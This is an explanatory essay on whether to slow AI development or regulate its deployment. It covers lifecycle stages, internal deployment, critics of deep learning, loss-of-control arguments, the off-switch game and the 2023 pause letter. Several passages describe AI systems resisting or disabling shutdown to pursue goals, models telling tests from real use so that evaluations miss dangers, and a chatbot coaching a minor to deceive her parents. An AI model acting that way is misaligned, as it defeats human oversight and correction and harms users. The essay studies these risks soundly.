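# Slowing AI development or regulating its deployment: the arguments about advanced AI risk

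## Where in an AI system's life a rule can act

Advanced AI risk is the possibility that AI systems more capable than today's will cause harm on a very large scale, either because people use them as weapons or because the systems act in ways that nobody can correct. People who take this risk seriously disagree about the remedy. Some want companies to develop AI more slowly, or to stop for a while. Others want development to continue, with outside control of the systems in use through tests, inspections, duties on users and liability for damage. The disagreement is older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, and it overlaps with a separate argument about whether present methods can lead to general intelligence at all. Some researchers who doubt that these methods can do so still want governments to oversee the resulting systems.

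A law on AI has to regulate something people do, such as renting chips, training a model, letting staff use it, selling it, or relying on it in a clinic. Much of the dispute is about which of these activities to regulate.

### The basic terms

Nearly all leading AI systems use deep learning. Developers feed examples to a neural network, a program made of many simple computing units in layers, and a training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections between units when the network gets an answer wrong. Nobody writes the rules the network ends up with, so even its developers often cannot explain or predict what it does. A large language model (LLM) is a deep learning system trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks.

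Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. That definition is too vague for a statute, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses several ways to make it more precise, including by technical inputs, measured capabilities and the setting in which a company deploys the model. The usual technical input is the amount of computation used in training. A compute threshold is an amount above which a legal duty applies.

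Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people do. Authors differ on how capable it must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, defines it as AI with human-level performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms people at nearly all such tasks.

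Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It can fail in simple ways. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that learned to collect a coin in a game where the coin was always in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system does a task correctly, not whether it can do the task at all. A model that drafts a sound legal brief one day and cites an invented precedent the next can do the task, but not reliably.

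### From research to a trained model

Suppose a fictional company, Northfield, builds a frontier model called Heron. Bengio and colleagues count six stages in a model's life, from data collection to monitoring after release, and note that they overlap in practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, uses three stages, research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different safeguards for each.

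Heron begins as small experiments and a lot of data cleaning, and few rules apply to either. The European Union's AI Act defines general-purpose AI models to exclude those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to the text in Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*. The MIT AI Risk Initiative mapped governance documents onto the stages of an AI system's life and found that they mention risks most often at deployment and during operation. A rule can still cover research if it applies to the company instead of the model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that such rules might start to apply once a developer's yearly spending on research or computation passes a certain level. They could then cover how the company handles its algorithmic secrets and whether it watches for sabotage by insiders.

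Pre-training comes next, in which Heron learns general patterns from a very large amount of text and images. The run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A government can find the suppliers and data centres that a project of this size depends on, so pre-training is the natural stage for a compute limit or a pause on large training runs. Shahar Avin's early *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* would require firms that provide computing power to check who their customers are and block some of them. It would also make training a very high-risk model a serious crime.

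A cap on the size of a single pre-training run would restrain capabilities less now than it would have a few years ago. According to Bengio and colleagues, capability gains have come increasingly from training after pre-training and from extra computation while the model works on an answer. Distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, also passes on abilities without a large run, and developers have become better at spreading training over several data centres.

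Northfield then refines Heron in post-training, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs the company wants and penalises those it does not. A rule at this point could require the company to justify each further step. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, called for structured safety documentation as a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documents would form a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described that standard as an aspiration and conceded that such rigour is hard to achieve with AI models.

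METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of what companies have promised, lists tests during training, before deployment and after it. It also lists separate promises to halt deployment and to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready. Northfield could keep the promise on deployment and continue training. Any rule that depends on a test also has the test's weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a test could miss a dangerous capability.

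### Use inside the company

Northfield's own staff use Heron before any customer does. Stix, Pistillo, Sastry and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced future systems in general to be used internally first. Heron writes code, runs experiments and helps to design its successor. If the successor does the same for the model after it, the process is called recursive self-improvement.

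Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why this stage has risks of its own. Internally, companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal system may also have permission to change the company's code or launch training runs, and no outside customer's chatbot has that permission. Outsiders see almost nothing of an internal system because they depend on what the company chooses to share. A released product generates complaints, news stories and independent research even if its maker doesn't want them.

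A rule here could require Northfield to test Heron, or to obtain permission, before staff use it for consequential work. Existing law requires much less. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, define deployment as making a model available to a third party. For internal use, they separately require large developers to assess catastrophic risks and send the state confidential summaries every quarter. Both statutes also call for a review before a company uses a model "extensively" inside, but neither defines the word. European law is less settled. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the AI Act applies once a company deploys a system internally or externally, and exempts only the research, testing and development before that. Kwon and Casper find that reading plausible but point out that detailed reports on a model are due when it goes on the market,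 so regulators may learn little about one that never does. A US Senate bill of 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers to hand over code and model weights (the learned connection strengths that make up a model) on request. However, its ban on deployment by developers who don't comply covers only systems that leave the developer's custody.

Better drafting would solve only part of the problem. Northfield describes Heron's work on its successor as research, but the work functions as ordinary operation. Staff may try the model on one task in March and rely on it for ten by June, without there ever being a moment that anyone would call deployment. Kwon and Casper suggest tying duties to what a system does, such as accessing sensitive infrastructure, though a regulator would often have to rely on the company's own account. Total computation in use is easier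 to check but tracks the danger less closely. Nuclear regulators face a comparable problem and keep inspectors on site. The equivalent proposal for AI is the embedded evaluator, an outside inspector with roughly an employee's access.

### Release, and use by a hospital or a bank

Northfield now wants to sell Heron. The law could require a test or a licence first, and the choice determines whether Northfield can go ahead if the result is bad or late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposed framework built around a mandatory evaluation by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could proceed without the evaluation. The requirement would therefore constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools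 to keep up, with liability for severe harms as the backstop. Under a licence, Northfield could not sell Heron until the regulator approved it. OpenAI once argued for licensing powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from CSIS, a Washington think tank, but CSIS saw a consensus emerging around a milder approach in which companies write and publish safety frameworks.

What a government can do after an AI model is released depends on how it was released. If Northfield keeps Heron on its own servers and sells access, an order to withdraw it can work. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports on a House bill that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. If Northfield publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, remove the safeguards and use it unmonitored, and no order can recall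 the copies. For an open-weight model, a rule on the developer can therefore prevent harm only if it applies by the time of release.

A hospital then buys access to Heron and uses it to summarise records and suggest diagnoses, while a bank uses it to screen loan applications. Each is now a deployer in legal terms, and the law can directly require it to test the system on its own cases first, have a person review decisions, keep records and report failures. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) pointed out that a state can enforce such duties against a hospital within its borders, even though it may have little hope of enforcing its rules against a developer abroad.

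Reliability matters most here. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI systems could beat physicians at diagnosis in certain simulated settings but lacked the consistency that clinical work requires. A duty on the hospital addresses that problem whether or not Heron counts as a frontier model, but it doesn't address what Heron did inside Northfield the year before.

Liability applies last, after a patient has been harmed. It can influence every earlier stage, since a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to test. But that depends on courts being able to trace the harm and divide the blame between hospital and developer, which is harder when an AI agent has acted by itself or several agents have interacted. It also depends on the company being able to pay, and no company could pay for the largest harms in this debate.

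### Capability, danger and legal reach

People who argue about slowing AI tend to mix together three questions: how capable AI will become, how dangerous it is at a given level of capability, and which stages of an AI system's life laws can apply to.

Forecasts cover only capability, and they vary widely. The scenarios for 2030 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* range from stagnation to faster progress. Danger depends on more than capability. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: a system able to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. The setting includes how critical the surrounding systems are and what the AI has permission to do. Heron is far less dangerous when it answers questions about lost parcels than when it has authority to rent servers and move money, though it is equally capable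 in both roles. Even a mediocre model is dangerous if it invents drug doses and hospital staff trust it.

Whether the law can reach an activity depends on more practical facts, such as whether an official can see it, whether the people doing it are within the jurisdiction, and whether anyone can undo it. A researcher who is convinced that LLMs will stall far short of AGI may well think a pause on training is pointless, but she still has to decide whether Northfield should need permission before Heron rewrites its production software, and what the hospital owes its patients. Someone who expects superintelligence within five years has a stronger motive for a rule on training, but is no better able to detect a training run in another country.

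Beliefs about capability affect the choice of stage in one respect. If a model could do its worst damage before any outsider has used it, a licence to release it would come too late, which is a reason to want an earlier rule. Whether the earlier rule would work depends on chips, inspectors and courts, and needs separate evidence.

### Pausing, pacing and rules on deployment

A pause halts some kind of AI development for a set time or until a condition is met. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it, for instance by limiting computation or requiring a waiting period between models. Deployment rules set conditions on the use of a trained model. They don't formally limit the speed of development, though they may affect it in practice.

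The same people often want more than one of these. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in June 2026 for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable but argued that the industry must slow down. His outline for legislation has five principles. Three are forms of oversight: risk assessments, audited tests and embedded evaluators. The other two concern speed, with a limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pacing of the frontier as a whole. A company can also tie its own speed to its safeguards, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described in August 2026.

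Deployment rules can also slow down or speed up development. A long wait for a release licence delays revenue, including some of the money that would fund the next model. But Stix and colleagues argue that companies may increasingly hold back external deployment to gain a competitive advantage. A strict release licence with no rule on internal use would give them more reason to do so. They would keep their best models in-house and use them to speed up research, where outsiders see least.

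A power to block internal use is both a way to regulate deployment and a way to slow development. It regulates deployment because it governs what a developer may do with its own trained model. It can slow development because, if Heron is barred from working on its successor, people or weaker models have to do that work. The length of the delay would depend on how much of the research AI already does. In 2025 Amodei said that AI wrote about 90 percent of Anthropic's internal code, a figure that Kwon and Casper cite. But writing code is only one part of research, and the figure does not measure how much longer the next model would take without AI's help.

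## Before 2023: doubts about deep learning and fears of losing control

Before 2023, two groups of researchers objected to the direction of AI for nearly opposite reasons. One group, writing mostly about existing systems, thought deep learning was too shallow and brittle to lead to general intelligence, and worried that people would rely on it anyway. The other, writing mostly about systems that had not yet been built, thought that a machine with a badly chosen goal might become too capable for anyone to stop.

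### What the doubters thought was missing

The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, described an experiment he had run in 1997. He trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, with one unit per digit, and used only even numbers for training. The networks copied some even numbers they hadn't met before, but they failed on all the odd ones. Given 15, for example, a network would answer 14. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so training had taught the networks to leave the last output unit off. Adding units and layers made no difference.

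Marcus saw the same weakness in deep learning twenty years later. It could interpolate, or handle cases that resembled its training examples, but it had no general way to extrapolate beyond them. The AI company DeepMind had trained a system that played many Atari games at or above the level of human experts. A more efficient successor failed at one of those games, Breakout, when researchers changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen models that answered questions about short passages. When they inserted distracting sentences into the passages, the models' average accuracy fell from 75 percent to 36 percent.

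Marcus listed ten problems with deep learning, including its need for enormous amounts of data, its difficulty in telling causes from correlations, and the lack of a straightforward way to build in what people already know, such as Newton's laws. Two others matter especially for regulation: its answers often could not be fully trusted, and engineers could not guarantee how a system would behave in new conditions. Aircraft designers can guarantee how a plane will behave because they combine parts whose performance they have already established.

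He thought deep learning lacked symbols, meaning variables and rules that apply to any value, as *f = ma* applies to masses nobody has ever weighed. He wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among many, in hybrid systems that used it for perception and symbols for reasoning. Apocalyptic worries still seemed to him like science fiction, and his own largest fear was that researchers would get stuck on methods that gave easy results.

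The copying experiment is good evidence about small networks with narrow training data. It is weaker evidence about very large ones, because developers can add enough varied examples to cover cases that were outside the training data. Marcus knew of this remedy and thought it worked better for images than for language. He said nobody had tried to use deep learning to answer questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. LLMs now answer such questions easily, though they still fail unpredictably elsewhere.

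*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argued that language models do not learn meaning. Language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, but the text used to train a language model contains only the forms. A model can therefore learn which words tend to go together without learning what they refer to or what a speaker intends by them. The paper used "stochastic parrot" to describe a system that stitches words together by probability in this way. It argued that the resulting text seems coherent because readers habitually look for a mind behind words. As evidence, the paper cited studies in which researchers removed accidental clues from tests of language understanding and found that models had been relying on them.

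Their premise fits models trained on text alone. Developers now also train models on images and reward them for good answers, so the argument would need restating for current systems. A model could also do a task without understanding its output. For example, a program with no communicative intent could write working code or an effective phishing email.

Most of the harms that Bender and colleagues described can occur regardless of what a model understands. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. Fluent text hides such mistakes, and synthetic text can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for its truth. Extremists could use it to fill recruitment forums with imaginary supporters. Training models also harmed the environment. By one estimate, an especially elaborate training procedure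 had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person.

Their remedies included collecting only as much training data as a team could document, and imagining how a project might fail before starting it. They also wanted the field to back off from ever larger language models, and asked whether policy could effectively regulate the models' use. This 2021 call to slow one kind of AI development came from researchers who thought the systems understood nothing. They were concerned about present costs and harms, not superintelligence.

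Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, named common sense as the main gap in AI. She meant both a great deal of everyday knowledge and the ability to use it to recognise situations, predict what will happen next and draw analogies with past experience. Human infants seem to start with a basic grasp of space, time, causes and other people, which nobody knew how to give a machine.

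Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thought that four fallacies made researchers overconfident. Several companies, for example, had promised self-driving cars by 2020, and none had delivered. The first fallacy was to treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence, which one critic had compared to calling the first monkey up a tree progress towards the moon. The second was to assume that tasks are easy or hard for machines if they are easy or hard for people, although machines had mastered Go but could not play charades. The third was to give programs and tests names like "reading comprehension" that overstated what the machines could do. The fourth was to assume that intelligence depends only on the brain and not on the rest of the body.

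These fallacies are reasons to distrust a forecast, but they do not show that it is wrong. Mitchell was careful about this distinction, reporting that researchers still disagreed over whether more layers and more data would produce understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing.

Yann LeCun, who had helped to create deep learning, had narrower doubts. His 2022 position paper, summarised in *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022), set out three unsolved problems: how machines could learn about the world largely by watching it, how they could reason and plan in ways compatible with how neural networks learn, and how they could represent events and plans at several levels of detail and timescales. The abstract, which Bill Benzon posted on the forum LessWrong, proposed a system built around a "world model", a component that predicts what will happen next.

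LeCun's design kept neural networks. Every module in it is differentiable, so a training procedure can calculate how a small change in each connection would affect the error, which is how neural networks learn. But he disagreed with the way LLMs work. An LLM generates text piece by piece, while LeCun's world model is non-generative, meaning that it predicts an abstract description of what comes next and leaves out unpredictable details. It might predict that the car ahead will turn left without predicting the movement of every leaf along the road.

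Marcus thought deep learning needed to be combined with symbolic methods, while LeCun thought a different kind of deep learning would be enough. If LeCun was right, a law written only for LLMs would not cover the systems that surpass them. His proposed system would also plan its own actions and act on built-in motivations, so it resembles the machine in the loss-of-control argument more than a text predictor does.

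### How people might lose control

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, made most of this argument before anyone had built a machine that could play master-level chess. Later writers added the part about shutdown. Put together, it runs:

1. People give a machine a goal that differs from what they really want.
2. The machine can pursue almost any goal better if it keeps running, so avoiding shutdown becomes a subgoal.
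3. The machine is better than people at whatever the contest requires.
4. By the time people notice the mistake, they can no longer correct it.

Wiener illustrated a mistaken goal with a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles nobody will buy. He also imagined a machine trained on war games that wins on points at the cost of national survival. He advised making certain, before starting a machine too fast to interrupt, that its goal is what we really want and not just "a colorful imitation of it". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later described a superintelligent climate system that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by eliminating people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom held that "any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal", and imagined a superintelligence that uses up the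 Earth's resources to make paperclips.

Mitchell quoted Bostrom and Russell but disagreed with them. She thought it implausible that a superintelligent machine could lack the common sense to see that people don't want so many paperclips. She argued that human intelligence is closely tied to emotions, desires and a sense of self, and that it isn't clear anyone could separate them.

Her objection works better against a machine that misunderstands its instructions than against one that understands what people would have preferred and pursues something else, as a con artist does. Her evidence also comes from human minds, and a machine built by other means might not share their structure. Still, Bostrom claims only that the combination is possible, and whether training is likely to produce it is an empirical question. The agent described earlier, which went to the coin's old position, shows that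 training can instil the wrong goal, but that agent was very simple. A wrong goal also does damage only in proportion to what the machine controls. The bottle factory's owner lost only money because the factory controlled only bottles.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) credits the step about shutdown to Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that self-preservation would be a useful subgoal for most machines, whatever their final goal. Russell's version was that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Suppose a coffee-fetching robot estimates a 5 percent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Disabling the switch would make success more likely, so a robot whose only goal is to fetch the coffee will disable it, even without any fear of death, if doing so interferes little enough with the task.

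Others replied that a machine would have no reason to resist being shut down unless somebody programmed it to preserve itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a 2015 article about the views of Facebook's AI expert for this position, and LeCun ran the company's AI research at the time. The reply fails as a general claim because the coffee robot would resist without such a program. But Omohundro's argument applies only to a machine that chooses actions by their expected results, can foresee its own shutdown, and has some means of preventing it. It barely applies to a program that answers one question and stops, because a shutdown would interrupt almost none of its work.

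The doubters' criticisms apply most directly to the step about superior ability. A system that cannot plan, or that fails when a game's paddle is moved, will not outmanoeuvre a government. Wiener's argument, however, did not require superintelligence, because a machine that is no cleverer than people can still be much faster. He noted that checkers programs could already beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning, though he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level of reasoning for a long time.

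Doubts about deep learning give a reason to expect superior ability later and by another method, but they don't rule it out. Marcus hoped that better techniques would one day automate scientific discovery, and LeCun was trying to build machines that plan. If either succeeded, he would supply the ability that the loss-of-control argument depends on.

Wiener argued that stopping a disaster requires both the power to intervene and the knowledge that you should, a point that people who rely on an off switch tend to miss. He compared the operator of a very fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who cannot stand because he can't sense where his limbs are. Similarly, the sorcerer's apprentice might drown while still looking up the spell to stop the broom from fetching water.

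Many failures are slower than that. The bottle factory's owner, for example, could have looked in the warehouse months earlier. The step is most plausible where a system acts fast, takes actions that are hard to reverse, or has some reason to hide what it does. Wiener's remedy was for people's understanding of their machines to develop as fast as the machines' performance, which is close to what advocates of pacing want today.

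### The off-switch game

Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, later used game theory to work out when a machine would have reason to let people switch it off.

Their game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot has an action in mind and moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure how much the human would value the action.

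Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The human knows which it is and always chooses correctly.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. The robot gains 4 by waiting instead of acting, its next best option, which equals the expected harm that the human's veto prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a fully rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would do good or harm.

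Waiting helps the robot only if the human's choice carries information. If the human decided whether to press the switch by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth half of 2, or 1, so the robot would do better to act.

The robot gains less from waiting as it becomes more confident that the action is good. If the probability that the action is good is *p*, and *p* is at least one half, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p*. The difference, 10(1 − *p*), falls to zero as *p* approaches 1. When *p* is 1, a perfect human would always approve, so the robot is indifferent between asking and not asking.

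Real people make mistakes, and this makes an otherwise indifferent robot resist. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 10*p* − 10*e*, which is better than acting only if *e* is smaller than 1 − *p*. The robot should therefore defer only if the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Gain from waiting | Human error rate above which the robot does better to act |
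|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a more realistic human, who errs mainly when little is at stake, and a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve. The robot's incentive to wait then equals the variance of its belief times how strongly the human's choice responds to the action's real value, minus a penalty. The penalty is the size of the robot's average estimate times the chance that the human overrules it. The robot's uncertainty and the human's good judgement both favour waiting, while a strong prior opinion on the robot's part counts against it.

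A robot should sometimes resist being switched off. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But an overconfident machine would also resist being switched off by competent adults.

A robot that is too uncertain about what people want will keep asking and get little done, and this problem grows with the number of actions it has to choose among. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the tradeoff between a robot that resists an irrational human and one that is too hesitant to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reworks the problem with a human of limited rationality and finds that uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for the robot to leave the switch alone.

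The game assumes that the robot already wants what is best for the human, which is much of what alignment is supposed to achieve. It also assumes a single decision, with the human as the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. The human in the worked example is also perfectly informed, whereas Wiener warned that the operator of a fast machine won't be. The result also doesn't show how a neural network will behave after training, because nobody writes down the network's goals and so nobody can simply specify the right amount of doubt.

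### Grace's case for thinking about a slowdown

A shutdown mechanism deals with a machine that already exists. Wiener had also questioned whether people should use new powers as fast as possible, but for years few people who feared extinction from AI took up the idea of slowing it down. Katja Grace (2022) found this odd in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She wrote that people around her had been willing to try designing a perfectly good superintelligence, yet thought it unrealistic to persuade others not to build a dangerous one.

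Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, used "slowing down" to mean three things: reducing the overall speed of progress, moving effort from riskier work to safer work, and halting some kinds of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. She was not certain of the case for catastrophe, and wrote an essay of counterarguments to it, which is listed as further reading for *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, a later interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

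Many of the objections Grace answered concerned rivals, such as the worry that careless developers or China will win if careful developers slow down. She replied with a series of simple games. In one, two players each have ten units of wealth. Building a weapon costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. Building is always the better choice, which is what people mean by an arms race. But suppose that if either player builds, there is a 50 percent chance of destroying everything. Building alone now has an expected value of −1, so a player whose rival holds back should hold back too. If the rival builds, holding back loses 10 units and building loses an expected 6, so the player should build. Each player's best choice is to match the other, which makes it worthwhile for them to talk.

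With the same payoffs, the game remains an arms race as long as the chance of disaster is below 45 percent. Above 90 percent, nobody should build the AI, whatever the rival does. Grace stressed that the numbers were invented, and in a more detailed model she found that careful work could be the better choice at much lower risks. In one case, the best policy was to put all effort into safety even though an unaligned AI had only a 7 percent chance of causing doom and the rival was racing at full speed. This was because half of the safety benefit also went to the rival, who was then likely to win with a safer system.

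The games show that rivalry alone doesn't cause a race and that much depends on what the players believe. A developer who agrees with Marcus that catastrophe is science fiction will put the risk near zero and see an ordinary arms race, whatever the actual risk is.

Grace answered the objection that worldwide coordination is hopeless by arguing that it doesn't always take a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, for example, because almost everybody knows that it would be bad for them. If advanced AI is as dangerous as some people fear, spreading good information would deter some of its development, and social disapproval and similar laws in different countries could deter more. The sand example is weaker than it looks, because some leading researchers disagreed about the dangers of AI, and a company may profit from a system for years before any general harm appears.

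She also denied that valuable technologies always get built. Her examples of restrained technologies included nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. These cases show that societies can hold back something useful for decades, but we can't infer from them how often such attempts succeed, because Grace collected examples of restraint without counting failures.

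Some of Grace's colleagues feared that asking for a slowdown would betray friends at AI companies, whose goodwill might matter for safety. She answered that those friends didn't want to destroy the world either, and had no right to endanger it. In surveys, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10 percent. Grace granted that companies might retaliate, but thought this should be called a risk of punishment, not disloyalty by those asking for caution.

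Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had argued that delay would achieve little, because chips were everywhere and other groups would catch up with the leader within a couple of years. Grace thought even a year or two could be valuable, because safety research would continue and public opinion or relations between countries might change. She suspected that her colleagues habitually treated limited effects as no effect, and so dismissed a rule as worthless if it missed some dangerous projects.

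She also did not think that regulators had to understand advanced AI to slow it down, since rules written by people who don't understand a subject slow things down every day, usually by accident. That argument is reasonable if the aim is to slow a whole field, but weak if the aim is to stop only the dangerous work, because a crude rule could delay safety research or push work to places where regulators cannot see it.

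Grace was least decided about the objection that moving faster might be safer. Steady progress now could prevent a sudden jump later, when one developer might pull far ahead of the others. Safety research may also work best on systems close to the dangerous ones, in which case a limited ability to slow down is worth saving until such systems exist. Grace said that these arguments could go either way and that she knew of no decisive analysis. She tentatively favored trying to slow AI in the near term.

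## 2023: the pause letter and the replies to it

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, published a letter asking the AI industry to slow down. Within days, some critics called the letter alarmist and others called it far too mild. Many signatories did not want, or did not expect, the pause it proposed.

### What the letter asked for

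The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest LLM, for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and cover all the key developers. If they could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. The protocols should ensure that any system meeting them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

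FLI also asked for measures that governments could have adopted without stopping any training runs. It wanted new regulators for AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large stocks of computing power, and watermarks to distinguish real material from synthetic. It also called for auditing and certification, liability for harm that AI causes, public money for safety research, and institutions that could cope with economic and political disruption.

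The proposed pause was narrow. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that it would affect only the few companies able to train anything larger than GPT-4, and that most AI research would continue and the public could keep using systems already on the market, including GPT-4.

The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" was also hard to define. On the day he signed, Marcus pointed out that OpenAI had published no details of the model's architecture or training data. FLI suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy, but an inspector would then have needed OpenAI's figure for GPT-4. FLI also conceded that the regulation it wanted would take longer than six months, but it hoped that a pause would let rival companies coordinate and would help create the political will to regulate.

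By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. Elon Musk, Stuart Russell, Stephen Omohundro and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed it. Gary Marcus, who five years earlier had thought apocalyptic worries about AI were science fiction, also signed.

### Why Marcus signed

Marcus had not changed his mind about the technology. Marcus, in *The Open Letter Controversy*, wrote that LLMs were still unreliable and not close to AGI, but that they could nevertheless "rip apart our social fabric". With the unstated steps filled in, his argument runs:

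1. LLMs are unreliable, and nobody knows how to fix this.
2. Companies are giving them to enormous numbers of people very quickly.
3. The companies are secretive and irresponsible, and almost no regulation restrains them.
4. A system that is unreliable and widely used can do great damage without being intelligent.
5. Rules and more trustworthy methods will take time to develop.
6. Developers should therefore slow down.

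Marcus's claim that an unintelligent system can be dangerous puzzled people who knew him as a critic of AI hype. He later defended it with examples in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. Propagandists can use a system that cannot tell fact from fiction, and an army might choose targets with one that makes things up. In 2023 he told senators about a chatbot, available to millions of children, that had coached a user posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to deceive her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man.

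Unreliability, rapid deployment and careless companies are all reasons to limit deployment. An unreliable model can't mislead the public if it stays in a laboratory, and a halt to training GPT-4's successors would not have made GPT-4 any safer. The time needed to write rules is some reason to pause training, since a technology is easier to regulate when it isn't changing. But a halt to new releases would have given regulators about as much time.

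The argument for a training pause needs a further premise. It could be that companies will release whatever they have trained, so the training run is the last point at which anyone can stop them. Marcus's complaint about corporate irresponsibility suggests this premise. Another possible premise is that a model can do serious harm before its release, but someone who thinks LLMs are far from AGI has less reason to believe that. Marcus said in May that he doubted a training pause would make much difference and would rather have paused the deployment of new models. In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, he described his signature as a call to slow down and concentrate on research into trustworthy and reliable AI.

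### Objections from others who doubted LLMs

FLI had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* as evidence of AI's profound risks. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They supported some of FLI's recommendations, including watermarks. But they thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do, and encouraged people to trust the output uncritically and to blame the machine instead of its builders.

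Gebru and colleagues were concerned about harms that were already happening. Companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data to make their products, synthetic media were spreading, and a few people were gaining a great deal of power. They mentioned artists whose work companies had used without permission and workers traumatised by filtering the output of generative systems. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model architectures, make it clear when people were looking at synthetic media, and take responsibility for what their products produced. Their statement mentions ChatGPT but does not blame any particular company. They also rejected the idea that the direction of AI development is already fixed and society can choose only its speed.

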